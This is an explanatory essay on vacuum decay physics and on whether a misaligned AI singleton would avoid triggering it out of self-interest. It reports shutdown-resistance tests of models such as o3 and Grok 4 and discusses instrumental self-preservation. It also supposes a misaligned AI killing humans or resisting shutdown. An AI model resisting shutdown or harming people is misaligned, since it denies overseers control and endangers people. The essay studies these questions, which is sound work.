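# Vacuum decay and self-preservation: would shared fate keep a misaligned AI careful?

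## What is vacuum decay, and could anyone cause it?

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which empty space drops into a state of lower energy. It would begin in a microscopic bubble, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy every atom in its path. The leading theory of particle physics suggests that our own space may be able to decay this way, although if undisturbed it should last vastly longer than the universe has existed. Physicists disagree about whether an extremely advanced civilisation could trigger the decay.

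Vacuum decay is relevant to AI safety because it would destroy the AI that caused it along with everyone else. The usual fear is that a powerful misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want, would harm people and go on running. Sharing its victims' fate matters to an AI only through its goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Survival is the standard example of an instrumental goal, since an AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible has to go on existing to prove them. The simplest case is a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to oppose it, such as one AI in control of the world. It could decide by itself whether to run a dangerous experiment.

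### False vacuum, true vacuum and the critical bubble

In modern physics the world consists of quantum fields, which have a value at every point in space, and particles are small disturbances in those values. The vacuum is the state with no particles, in which each field rests at a value where any slight change would take energy. More than one such state can exist. If ours is not the lowest in energy, it is a false vacuum, stable against small disturbances but higher in energy than some other state, the true vacuum. It is like a ball in a hollow on a hillside, which stays there until something knocks it over the rim, even though the foot of the hill is lower. Physicists call a long-lived false vacuum metastable.

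A field can reach a lower-energy value without an outside push, because quantum mechanics lets it tunnel through the barrier in between even when it lacks the energy to climb over it. The jump happens in a small region. At the region's edge, called the bubble wall, the field passes through the high-energy values that separate the two states, so forming the wall takes energy.

Take a spherical bubble of radius R with a thin wall. Let σ be the energy in each unit of wall area, and ε the energy that each unit of volume releases when it changes state. The total energy of the bubble is then

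E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

The energy needed to form a bubble's wall grows with the square of its radius, while the energy released inside grows with the cube. The bubble's total energy therefore rises with radius at first, peaks at the critical radius, R = 2σ/ε, and then falls. A smaller bubble loses energy by shrinking, so it vanishes, while a larger one loses energy by growing, so it keeps growing. Anyone trying to make a bubble deliberately would have to supply the peak energy, 16πσ³/(3ε²). Because energy is conserved, a bubble that tunnels out of undisturbed space must have zero total energy, so it appears at R = 3σ/ε, already past the critical radius.

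*Destroying the universe*, an essay posted on a web forum in 2026, notes that bubbles in fizzy drinks follow the same rule. They take a moment to appear after the bottle is opened, and they form on its sides, where the surface already provides part of each bubble's boundary.

Once a bubble passes the critical size, it expands faster and faster. The energy released as it grows goes into the wall, and because volume grows faster than area, each patch of wall carries more and more energy. The wall has mass, so it never reaches the speed of light, but it soon comes extremely close. There would be almost no warning, because light from the approaching wall travels only slightly faster than the wall does. If a wall set out from 100 light years away and moved one part in a billion slower than light, it would arrive about three seconds after the light it emitted at the start. Nobody nearby could outrun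 it, though the expansion of space might carry some very distant galaxies out of its reach.

However, Dejan Stojkovic, a physicist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, and his colleagues calculated that stars and planets slow a bubble down, and worked out the burst of light that astronomers might then see. According to Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe*, Stojkovic tentatively advises anyone who sees the burst to go to the beach.

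Inside the bubble, electrons and other particles would have much larger masses, and atoms as we know them could not exist. In 1980, Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia added gravity to the calculation. Our vacuum has an energy close to zero, so a lower state would have negative energy, and under general relativity a space full of negative vacuum energy stops expanding and collapses. They expected the interior to end in a singularity, which would rule out any new kind of order developing there, even "some structures capable of knowing joy". If they were right, whoever started the bubble could not leave a successor inside it.

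### How long our vacuum should last

The Standard Model, the theory that covers all known particles and every force except gravity, includes the Higgs field, which gives electrons, quarks and other particles their mass. This field may not be in its state of lowest energy. Its energy at large field values depends on a number called the quartic coupling, which changes with the energy scale. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers this number. In the Standard Model it crosses zero near 10¹⁰ GeV, according to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), a review from November. (One GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton, and collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, reach about 10⁴ GeV.) Beyond the crossing, the field can have less energy than it has in our vacuum, which makes our vacuum a false one.

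Whether this happens depends on the exact mass of the top quark. According to the review, the vacuum is absolutely stable if that mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. The measured value is 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, according to *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026). This is only about one standard deviation above the threshold, so the measurements favour metastability but don't settle the question. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz calculated in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (2017) that ruling out absolute stability at three standard deviations would require knowing the top mass to within 0.25 GeV.

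The calculation also assumes that the Standard Model holds up to the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity become important. This assumption is a larger source of doubt than the measurements, because nobody has tested the model anywhere near that energy. Undiscovered particles that interact with the Higgs field could change the odds of decay or remove the lower-energy state altogether.

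If the vacuum is metastable, it is still expected to last far longer than the universe's current age of about 10¹⁰ years. Andreassen and colleagues estimated its lifetime at 10¹⁶¹ years, and at more than 10⁶⁵ years with 95% confidence. Scientific American reports that their result implies a chance of about one in 10⁶⁰⁶ that a bubble would have reached us by now. This roughly matches the lifetime estimate, because the region from which a bubble could have reached an observer grows with the fourth power of time (three powers for space and one for time). The estimated lifetime is 10¹⁵¹ times the age of the universe, and 10¹⁵¹ to the fourth power is 10⁶⁰⁴.

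Other calculations give very different exponents but also find that decay is extremely far off. In *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024) changed one contribution to the decay rate by 6% and found a slightly shorter lifetime for the vacuum. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that one decay should now occur every 10⁷⁹⁰ years in a region about 3.3 billion light years across in each direction, compared with the earlier figure of 10⁷⁹⁴ years. The other uncertainties in the calculation are much larger than this factor of 10,000.

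A field's interactions with its surroundings might delay vacuum decay further. In *Cosmic Lockdown* (2025), Robson Christie and colleagues modelled a field in contact with other fields in an expanding universe, and found that the contact strongly suppressed tunnelling. Stray interactions disrupt the delicate states inside a quantum computer in much the same way. Their model is simplified, and they want more realistic ones before they apply the idea to the Higgs field, according to *The Universe Seems to Be Stuck in Place* (Nield, 2026).

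### What physicists think about triggering it

Spontaneous decay is therefore not a practical worry. Triggered decay needs separate consideration, because an experimenter can arrange matter and energy in ways that chance does not. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked physicists about it for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, in what they believe is the first structured survey on the question. They approached 105 researchers with expertise in quantum field theory and cosmology. Twenty replied, of whom 85% had published on vacuum decay.

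The survey had two main questions. One asked how likely it is that our vacuum is only metastable, and the mean answer was 45.6%. The other asked how likely it is, assuming the vacuum is metastable, that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce a decay, on purpose or by accident. The reported mean was 18.8%.

Neither mean reflects the views of many respondents. On metastability, six chose 50%, often to say that nobody can know. Seven chose figures between 70% and 95%, mainly because the Standard Model predicts metastability, and the remaining seven chose 10% or less, many of them because they distrust the Standard Model at such energies. Answers on triggering were more sharply split, with eleven of the 20 respondents answering zero and five answering 90% or more.

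The 18.8% mean also does not fit those counts. Five answers of at least 90%, plus the single answers of 10% and 50% that the paper describes, would make the mean of the 20 answers at least 25.5%. Either the mean or the counts must be wrong. The counts seem more reliable, because the paper ties them to the reasons respondents gave.

Twenty people is a small sample. Some physicists declined because they feared headlines about dangerous accelerators, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear lowered some of the answers. Researchers in China could not open the Google form. Among respondents who had published on vacuum decay and rated their own answers highly, the mean answer on triggering was 36.3%, according to *Vacuum Decay*, the forum version of the survey.

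The split reflects two arguments about what technology can add to nature. Four of the eleven who answered zero reasoned that the universe began extremely hot and dense, and that every violent event a laboratory could stage has probably happened somewhere in the 13.7 billion years since, without causing vacuum decay. Respondents at the other end reasoned that a sufficiently motivated civilisation with unlimited technology can do whatever the laws of physics permit. They suggested artificial black holes and accelerators as large as the radius of the Sun.

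### What a trigger would take

Physicists can check these arguments in detail only for the Higgs field, where the results favour the sceptics without quite proving them right. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that a seed for the decay would consist of about 1,000 Higgs bosons (the particles of the Higgs field) on top of one another. *Destroying the universe* puts the energy needed below a kilojoule, which is about what it takes to lift 100 kilograms by one metre.

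The hard part is getting the Higgs bosons into the right configuration. When two particles collide, at any energy, the chance of producing 1,000 Higgs bosons in that configuration is exponentially small, and Strumia found it comparable to the chance of spontaneous decay. A fireball of many particles doesn't help, since the decay rate stays exponentially small at every temperature. Dense matter makes decay even harder to trigger. Particles get their mass from the Higgs field, so a stronger field makes the matter heavier, and the extra energy this requires stabilises the vacuum.

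Strumia speculated that a wave of Higgs bosons converging on one point might trigger vacuum decay. The essay *Destroying the universe* examines what this would take. Higgs bosons fall apart almost at once, so someone would have to make them on the spot, most plausibly by colliding muons (heavy relatives of the electron) with their antiparticles. The accelerator would be about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Forming the wave would be harder. Ordinary collisions produce Higgs bosons at particular places, whereas the wave needs each boson to spread over an entire shell and move inwards in step with the others. Each muon and its antiparticle would have to arrive already in a matching state, and a great many such pairs would have to arrive together. *Destroying the universe* gives a 10% chance that an advanced civilisation could manage this if the Higgs vacuum is metastable.

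Tiny black holes would be a simpler trigger, if they work. Ruth Gregory, Philipp Burda and Ian Moss calculated in 2015 that black holes with a mass of an ounce or so could seed bubbles of true vacuum, as salt seeds bubbles in water that is about to boil. More recent calculations count against this. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds that black holes speed up the decay only weakly, and that the effect fades as their mass approaches zero. *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (2026) finds that, in simplified models where small black holes throw out very fast bubbles, the bubbles radiate their energy away and slow down before the decay can run away. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026), a first-principles calculation in three dimensions of space, concludes that black holes are most likely not sufficient to trigger decay, including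 for the Higgs field.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that small black holes trigger decay at 20%, and the chance that an advanced civilisation could make them, if so, at 30%. Colliding two particles at the Planck energy might also trigger decay, but with today's acceleration methods this would require a machine nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

Assuming a 70% chance that the Higgs vacuum is metastable, the two Higgs routes together give roughly a 10% chance that anyone could ever trigger a decay. A separate route runs through quantum gravity, the still unknown theory that would join gravity to the rest of physics. String theory, one candidate, predicts a vast number of metastable vacua. The essay gives an 80% chance that our vacuum is metastable in this way and, if it is, a 20% chance that someone could exploit it, which makes 16%. All the routes together give about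 25%.

The 20% that makes up most of that 25% has the least support. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* names collisions at the Planck energy as a possible trigger, but expresses doubt that a collision of a few particles would create the ordered state a bubble needs, and gives the 20% only as a forced guess.

Multiplying the survey's two means gives about 9%, or 12% with the mean that fits the counts, so the essay's estimate is higher than the average respondent's. The comparison is loose, because the survey question includes accidents and the essay is about deliberate triggering. Both figures are also estimates of whether any trigger exists, whereas an AI considering a particular experiment would have to work out the chance that that experiment would set off a decay.

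Stone and colleagues state that their findings have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics facilities, and cosmic rays have long produced collisions far more energetic than any machine can. According to the essay, a deliberate trigger is very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or even the whole solar system. Survey respondents who thought decay possible generally expected inducing it to be a serious technological challenge even for a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy. An AI would therefore probably face the choice of whether to trigger decay only after it had spread well beyond one star.

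## Why might shared fate make a misaligned AI careful?

If a misaligned AI ever learns how to trigger vacuum decay, there may be nobody left with the power to stop it. It might still hold back for its own sake, because it would share the fate of everyone else. The argument that this shared fate would restrain the AI runs as follows:

1. The AI has final goals that it needs a future to achieve.
2. Vacuum decay would end that future.
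3. The AI knows this.
4. The AI acts as one agent, so no part of it will run the risk against the interests of the whole.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid vacuum decay, whether or not it cares about humans.

An AI with a reason to avoid vacuum decay might still risk causing it, since a large enough gain could be worth a small enough chance of disaster.

Shared fate could give even a very powerful AI a reason to be careful. An engineered pandemic would kill people and leave computers running, so an AI that wanted humans out of its way might find one useful. It might hold back while it still needed people to run power stations and make chips, or while it feared retaliation, but both reasons fade as the AI grows stronger. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that deterrence keeps the peace between states only when their powers are roughly comparable, and they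 doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. The danger from vacuum decay doesn't depend on anyone's ability to retaliate, and a singleton is as exposed to it as the weakest agent.

### Survival as a means to other goals

The claim that an AI needs a future goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot that wants only to play chess. It would resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies drives and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

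The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they would help an agent with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument about survival applies to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future, because such an agent can act to bring its goal about if it is still around. He concluded that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, even an agent that places no final value on its own life would care about survival to some degree.

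Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent AI might have no goal except counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. So nobody can rely on a very intelligent AI to become kind, but the argument from shared fate doesn't require kindness, because even a sand-counting AI needs the sand to exist.

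Software can move between machines and make exact copies of itself, so Bostrom thinks that preserving one particular body or program need not matter much to an AI. He regards keeping one's final goals as in a sense more fundamental than survival. An AI with a thousand copies would lose little if one data centre burned down, because the remaining copies would pursue the same goals. But vacuum decay would destroy every copy the bubble could reach, so even an AI that was indifferent to losing a machine would have reason to avoid it.

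Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an agent that fits the argument even better, the "wise singleton". It faces no rival, is patient enough to care about the very distant future, and understands the risks that could end everything. It would treat vacuum decay with great care, but only because Bostrom defined it as patient and alert to these risks. He used the idea to work out which abilities would be enough, given time, to settle much of the reachable universe, not to predict that real AIs would be wise.

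### Two reasons for restraint

An AI could want to avoid vacuum decay because it wants to survive, or because decay would destroy something in the world that it wants. An AI with one of these motives usually has the other, but not always.

Suppose an AI wants a stone monument to stand for as long as possible. Once it has built the monument and handed it over to a reliable guard, its goal no longer depends on its own survival, so it could let someone switch it off. It would still object to vacuum decay, which would destroy the monument and the guard. An AI that wanted only to keep running would not care about the monument, but it would also object to decay, which would end it.

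So an AI that doesn't mind shutdown may still be careful with the vacuum. Some researchers try to design AIs that way. If they succeed, the AI would have no wish to survive, and whether it stayed careful would depend on whether it wanted anything else that needs the universe to last.

The distinction also helps identify the strongest objections. Most criticism of instrumental convergence concerns survival, power and resources, and much of it doesn't challenge the idea that the AI has a stake in the world.

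### Would a superintelligent AI pursue its own survival?

Critics argue that an agent will not necessarily do what would help it achieve its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

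In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad points out that an AI may have many final goals at once, and that survival could serve one while conflicting with another, such as respect for human preferences. Predicting what the AI will do requires knowing all its goals and how much weight each one has. He adds that an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, would greatly hinder many final goals, and uses this to argue against the claim that AIs would resist shutdown even when they were about to cause such a catastrophe. Applied to vacuum decay, this point favours restraint, because an AI with many goals has more to lose, even though it has less reason to put survival above everything else.

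The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a more technical challenge in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow supposes that nobody knows anything about a superintelligent agent's desires, and so treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. No outcome can then be expected to please the agent more than any other. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Gallow proved that, for any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. In a single choice between running a dangerous experiment and leaving it alone, it would have a 50% chance of favouring the experiment.

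Gallow did find some tendencies in longer sequences of choices. One is a bias towards acts that leave more choices open later, which matters for vacuum decay in two opposite ways.

The bias can make an AI unlikely to trigger decay deliberately. Suppose the AI can either trigger decay for certain now, or wait and then choose any one of 99 other outcomes, each equally certain. If its desires are drawn at random, each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has only a 1 in 100 chance of choosing decay.

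An agent with random desires could rarely want vacuum decay and still often risk causing it by accident. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If there are at most ten rounds, the agent can stop before any one of them or play all ten, which makes eleven possible plans. Only one plan takes the safe option at the start, so if every plan is equally likely, the agent has a 10 in 11 chance of pulling the trigger in the first round. If it plays all ten rounds, it has about a 16% chance of surviving. A physics experiment that might destroy everything, but would open up new technology if it didn't, has the same structure.

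Both results depend on how one counts possible outcomes. Thorstad makes this objection to a related theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards, it tends to be best to keep more options open. Shutdown leads only to itself, so few assignments favour it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would tend to enter Dreamland. If that prediction seems silly, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The 99-outcome example has the same weakness, because counting decay on Monday and decay on Tuesday as separate outcomes could shift the odds.

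### What the defenders reply

Defences of the convergence thesis have moved away from the claim that nearly all agents seek survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis, but thinks it might predict little unless one knows something about an agent's goals. In his framework, each option leaves the agent with a set of prospects, where a prospect is a list of outcomes and their probabilities. If option A keeps open every prospect that option B does, an agent can do at least as well by choosing A, whatever its goals. Often each option keeps open some prospects that the other doesn't, and then power alone can't rank them.

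Under this framework, an AI that could deliberately trigger vacuum decay today or at any later time loses nothing by waiting, unless it wants decay to happen soon.

Running a risky experiment gives the AI access to outcomes that need the new technology, but each comes with some chance of vacuum decay. Not running it avoids that chance but closes off those outcomes. Neither option offers all the outcomes of the other, so even an AI that values its power needs to weigh the size of the gain against the size of the risk.

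Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That helps the argument from shared fate, which is mainly about a singleton. An AI in control of the world can already bring about most of what any goal might call for. Few goals would lead it to give up that ability, and it has little power left to gain by taking risks.

Cappelen and colleagues accept Gallow's point that some traditional arguments may fail when nothing is known about an AI's goals, but they suggest assuming more about its circumstances. If people kept destroying AIs, replacing them with better models and taking the products of their work, a desire for self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. This may be right about AIs under human control, but it hardly applies to a singleton, which has no one to fear.

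Nobody will choose an AI's desires at random. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but calls it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. Most tasks that people would train an AI to do need a working universe. AIs that people might really build are therefore more likely than Gallow's imaginary one to have goals that need a future, though training can also produce goals that nobody intended.

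Tests on existing models do not settle whether they want to survive. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

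Two follow-ups point in different directions. Researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, and the resistance disappeared, which would be odd if the models wanted to survive. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, according to Chin (2026) in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. Chin reviews these and similar tests and concludes that none of them demonstrates a survival drive like an animal's, since the models had a task and shutdown got in the way of it.

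Taking comfort from shared fate involves a trade-off. If AIs strongly pursue survival, they have a motive to be careful with the vacuum, but also to stop humans from switching them off. If the critics are right and AIs don't strongly pursue survival, a takeover becomes less likely, but nobody can count on self-preservation to keep an AI away from dangerous physics. Its caution would then have to come mostly from its interest in the world.

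### A parallel case: AIs that fear their successors

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has applied similar reasoning to AI self-improvement. Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most such AIs would have good reason not to, because a more capable AI threatens its less capable maker in the same way that it threatens humans.

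Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The new AI starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to disable it, it destroys the maker. Giving the new AI a copy of the same goal might not help, because if each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same metal.

Sharing a single objective could fail too, because a trained system may end up wanting something that was only correlated with reward during training. The first AI might have come to value bending metal into clips. Its successor might discover that casting them is faster and come to value casting. There would be more paper clips, but the first AI would consider the project a failure.

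Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest and keeping the goals the hardest. An AI would therefore see the problem before it could solve it, and would wait. He predicted that AI progress would stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the decision were left to AIs.

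Here, too, an AI would refrain from something dangerous to humans for reasons of its own. But Salib has to account for competition, since an AI that holds back could lose out to one that doesn't. He argues that AIs could cooperate to avoid this more easily than humans can. A singleton doesn't have this problem as long as it really acts as one agent.

Salib allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that perfectly shared its highest priorities, so it would mainly be protecting its goals. But he expects many AIs to have goals that refer to themselves, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. An AI that wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself can't hand the job to a successor, so it has to survive to achieve its goal.

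An AI should fear vacuum decay more than a misaligned successor, because decay would leave no successor of any kind. But Salib would expect careless self-improvement to produce a misaligned successor, whereas the chance that any one experiment sets off a decay might be tiny. An AI could therefore refuse to improve itself and still, without contradiction, decide that the experiment was worth the risk.

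### Whom the restraint protects

If the argument works, it gives a misaligned AI a reason not to risk vacuum decay, but none of its premises is about humans, who benefit only if they are still alive. The AI would probably not face the choice of whether to take that risk until it had spread well beyond one star, long after it had decided what to do about humanity. By then it could have released a pandemic or used up Earth's materials without sharing humanity's fate.

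Fear of vacuum decay could make matters worse for people. An AI that believed a trigger was possible would want to keep everyone else from building one, including any surviving humans who still did physics. An AI that cared about humans would limit itself to methods such as persuasion, inspections and agreements, but a misaligned AI could kill the physicists. The misaligned AI's caution would also protect any life around distant stars from a decay it might otherwise have triggered, though it might still threaten that life in other ways.

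## Would everything the AI values be destroyed?

The argument for restraint assumes that vacuum decay would end the AI's whole future. Stone and colleagues write, a little more narrowly, that a bubble would destroy "the accessible universe as we know it". Because space is expanding, some places are too far away for even a light-speed bubble to reach. An AI with colonies in such places, or on their way there, could lose a great deal without losing everything. The argument for restraint therefore assumes that s, the share of what the AI values that would survive, is zero.

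### How far a bubble can travel

Gravity holds our galaxy together with 54 others in the Local Group. Beyond the Local Group, galaxies are moving apart, and the farther apart two of them are, the faster the distance between them grows. Light sent now to a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive, because the expansion is accelerating and the remaining distance grows faster than the light can cross it. The distance beyond which this happens is called the cosmological event horizon, and it also limits how far a vacuum decay bubble can spread.

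*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the horizon at 16.5 billion light years, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it, less than 5% of those that astronomers could observe in principle. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed the horizon. Neither a bubble released today nor a colony ship that left today could ever reach them.

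Only the expansion of space can put two probes permanently out of reach of each other's light-speed disasters. A commenter on the forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions would be safe because they would separate at nearly twice the speed of light. Another pointed out that speeds don't add up in this way. Two probes that each travel at 70% of light speed move at about 94% of it relative to each other, so a light-speed disaster at one can still catch the other.

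That protection lasts only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, may be weakening. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports evidence at 3 to 4 standard deviations that dark energy varies over time. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) finds that the strength of this evidence depends on which datasets are combined, though no single dataset accounts for it. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported that the acceleration continues today, but the horizon depends on whether it continues in the future. In one model, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found a 93.8% preference for dark energy eventually turning negative, which might make the universe collapse. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls such a collapse a remote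 possibility. If the acceleration stopped for good, there would be no horizon, and a bubble would eventually catch every colony travelling slower than the bubble.

### One bubble with a late start

Suppose an AI sends out colony ships in all directions at almost the speed of light, and after a time T an experiment at home sets off a decay. It helps to measure distances on a map that stretches with space, so that each galaxy keeps its place. In a universe that expands exponentially, the horizon stays at a fixed physical distance while the galaxies move outwards past it, so on the map it shrinks. The Hubble time t_H is the time in which distances grow by a factor of about 2.7. A bubble released at time T therefore reaches only a fraction

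d = exp(−T/t_H)

of the map distance that the first ships can reach. Volume goes with the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable volume that survives is

s = 1 − exp(−3T/t_H).

*Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues, 2015) gives the Hubble time as about 17 billion years, counting dark energy alone. If T is a billion years, d is 0.943 and s is 16.2%.

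Ord calculated how many galaxies a civilisation would lose by delaying its departure. These figures can be used as a check, because the galaxies beyond the reach of a late bubble are also beyond the reach of a traveller who leaves equally late.

| Time before the bubble starts | Bubble's reach, as a share of the horizon distance | Volume that survives | Ord's estimate of galaxies lost by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
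| 10 million years | 99.94% | 0.18% | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 99.4% | 1.7% | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | 94.3% | 16% | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | 56% | 83% | about 80% |

Ord's numbers are rounded and include the matter in the universe, which the simple formula leaves out. Adding matter at the densities Ord uses changes 16.2% to about 16.6%, so the omission makes little difference.

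The speed of the colony ships matters far more. Ships that average a fraction b of light speed can reach only a fraction b of the horizon distance, so the surviving share of what they settle is 1 − (d/b)³. With a billion-year head start, this is 13.6% at 99% of light speed, 2.2% at 95%, and zero below 94.3%. Ord notes that expansion slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes, so it would have to speed up again. But if stars and planets slow a bubble down, as Stojkovic's group calculated, more colonies would escape.

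The calculation also counts a galaxy as lost no matter how long the AI used it before the bubble arrived. The AI's first ships would reach a galaxy halfway to the horizon after about 12 billion years, and the bubble would arrive about 2 billion years later. How much those 2 billion years matter depends on the AI's goals.

When the experiment goes wrong in this example, the ships have travelled about a billion light years, and the bubble will destroy every settlement behind them. Only the ships at the very front and whatever they go on to found will survive. The surviving region begins about 15.6 billion light years out, and the first ships won't arrive there for almost 50 billion years. The AI would have to wait about 12 billion years before any existing colony was out of reach of a bubble released at home.

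### Many bubbles

The appendix to *Destroying the universe* considers a harder case, in which every settled galaxy has some chance of triggering a decay. N is the expected number of bubbles if colonists settled every galaxy inside the horizon. With 20 billion galaxies and a one in a million chance for each, N would be 20,000.

Start with colonists who travel at light speed and trigger any decay as soon as they arrive. Take the horizon distance as 1, and consider a galaxy at distance r from home. For a bubble to destroy it, the colonists must travel from home to the place where the bubble starts, and the bubble must then travel on to the galaxy, all within a total distance of 1. The places where such a bubble could start fill an ellipsoid, the set of points whose distances from home and from the galaxy add up to less than 1. Its volume is (1 − r²)/8 of the volume inside the horizon. The expected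 number of bubbles in it is N(1 − r²)/8, so the chance that there are none, and the galaxy survives, is

exp(−N(1 − r²)/8).

For N = 100, a galaxy near home has about a 4 in a million chance of surviving. The chance approaches 1 at the edge, as r approaches 1, because a bubble behind the frontier moves at the same speed as the colonists and never catches up. Averaged over all galaxies, about 10% survive. For large N, the surviving share is close to 12/N, so ten times as many bubbles leave about a tenth as many galaxies.

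More realistic colonists would travel at a fraction b of light speed and trigger vacuum decay a time T after settling a galaxy. This delay shortens each bubble's remaining reach by the same factor d as before. The outcome depends on whether b or d is larger.

If b is larger than d, the colonies outrun the bubbles. A bubble can hit a galaxy close to the frontier only if it starts near that galaxy, and the region where such a bubble could start shrinks to nothing at the frontier. The volume of this region is proportional to the cube of the galaxy's distance from the frontier, so the surviving share falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of N. For example, eight times as many bubbles would halve the surviving share.

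If b is smaller than d, bubbles from far behind can overtake the frontier. Even the outermost colony then has a dangerous region of fixed size, about (d − b)/8 of the volume inside the horizon when b is close to 1. Its chance of survival is roughly exp(−N(d − b)/8), and colonies further in do worse. If ships travel at 99% of light speed and the delay is 10 million years, an outermost colony's chance of survival is 31% with 1,000 bubbles and about 8 in a million with 10,000.

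If the delay T is short compared with the Hubble time t_H, the colonies outrun the bubbles only if their speed falls short of light speed by a fraction smaller than T/t_H. This is hard to achieve. Kashyap and colleagues considered ships travelling at 99.995% of light speed, where time on board runs 100 times slower than on Earth. At that speed, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would strike the front of the ship at about room temperature, and collisions with dust would seriously endanger it. Even these ships would outrun the bubbles only if no colony triggered a decay within about 850,000 years of being founded. Why an AI's own colonies might trigger one depends on whether the AI still acts as one agent, which is discussed later.

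### What distant copies are worth

The volume that survives is a good measure of s for an AI that wants as much as possible of something it can make anywhere, such as paper clips. It can be a poor measure for other goals. The AI that counts the sand on Boracay has s = 0 however many galaxies it settles, because every grain is on Earth. An AI that only wants some copy of itself to keep running would lose almost nothing if one copy were sure to escape.

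Kashyap and colleagues calculated what this second kind of agent would gain against spontaneous decay. If two copies are already beyond each other's reach, the longer-lived one lasts on average 1.5 times as long as a single copy would. For n copies the factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, so the last of ten copies lasts about 2.9 times as long. The copies would have to leave the Local Group, which is about 5 million light years across, because within it gravity keeps them together.

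An AI would also have to trust copies it could never hear from. A ship that goes more than halfway to the horizon can't send a reply that reaches home, and the surviving region in the billion-year example begins far beyond the halfway point. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats this as a fundamental barrier because no technology can overcome it. Ord warns that a civilisation's values might drift over such long periods until its original aims fail. If the distant copies came to want something else, their survival would be worth little to the AI that sent them.

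### Could anything live in the new vacuum?

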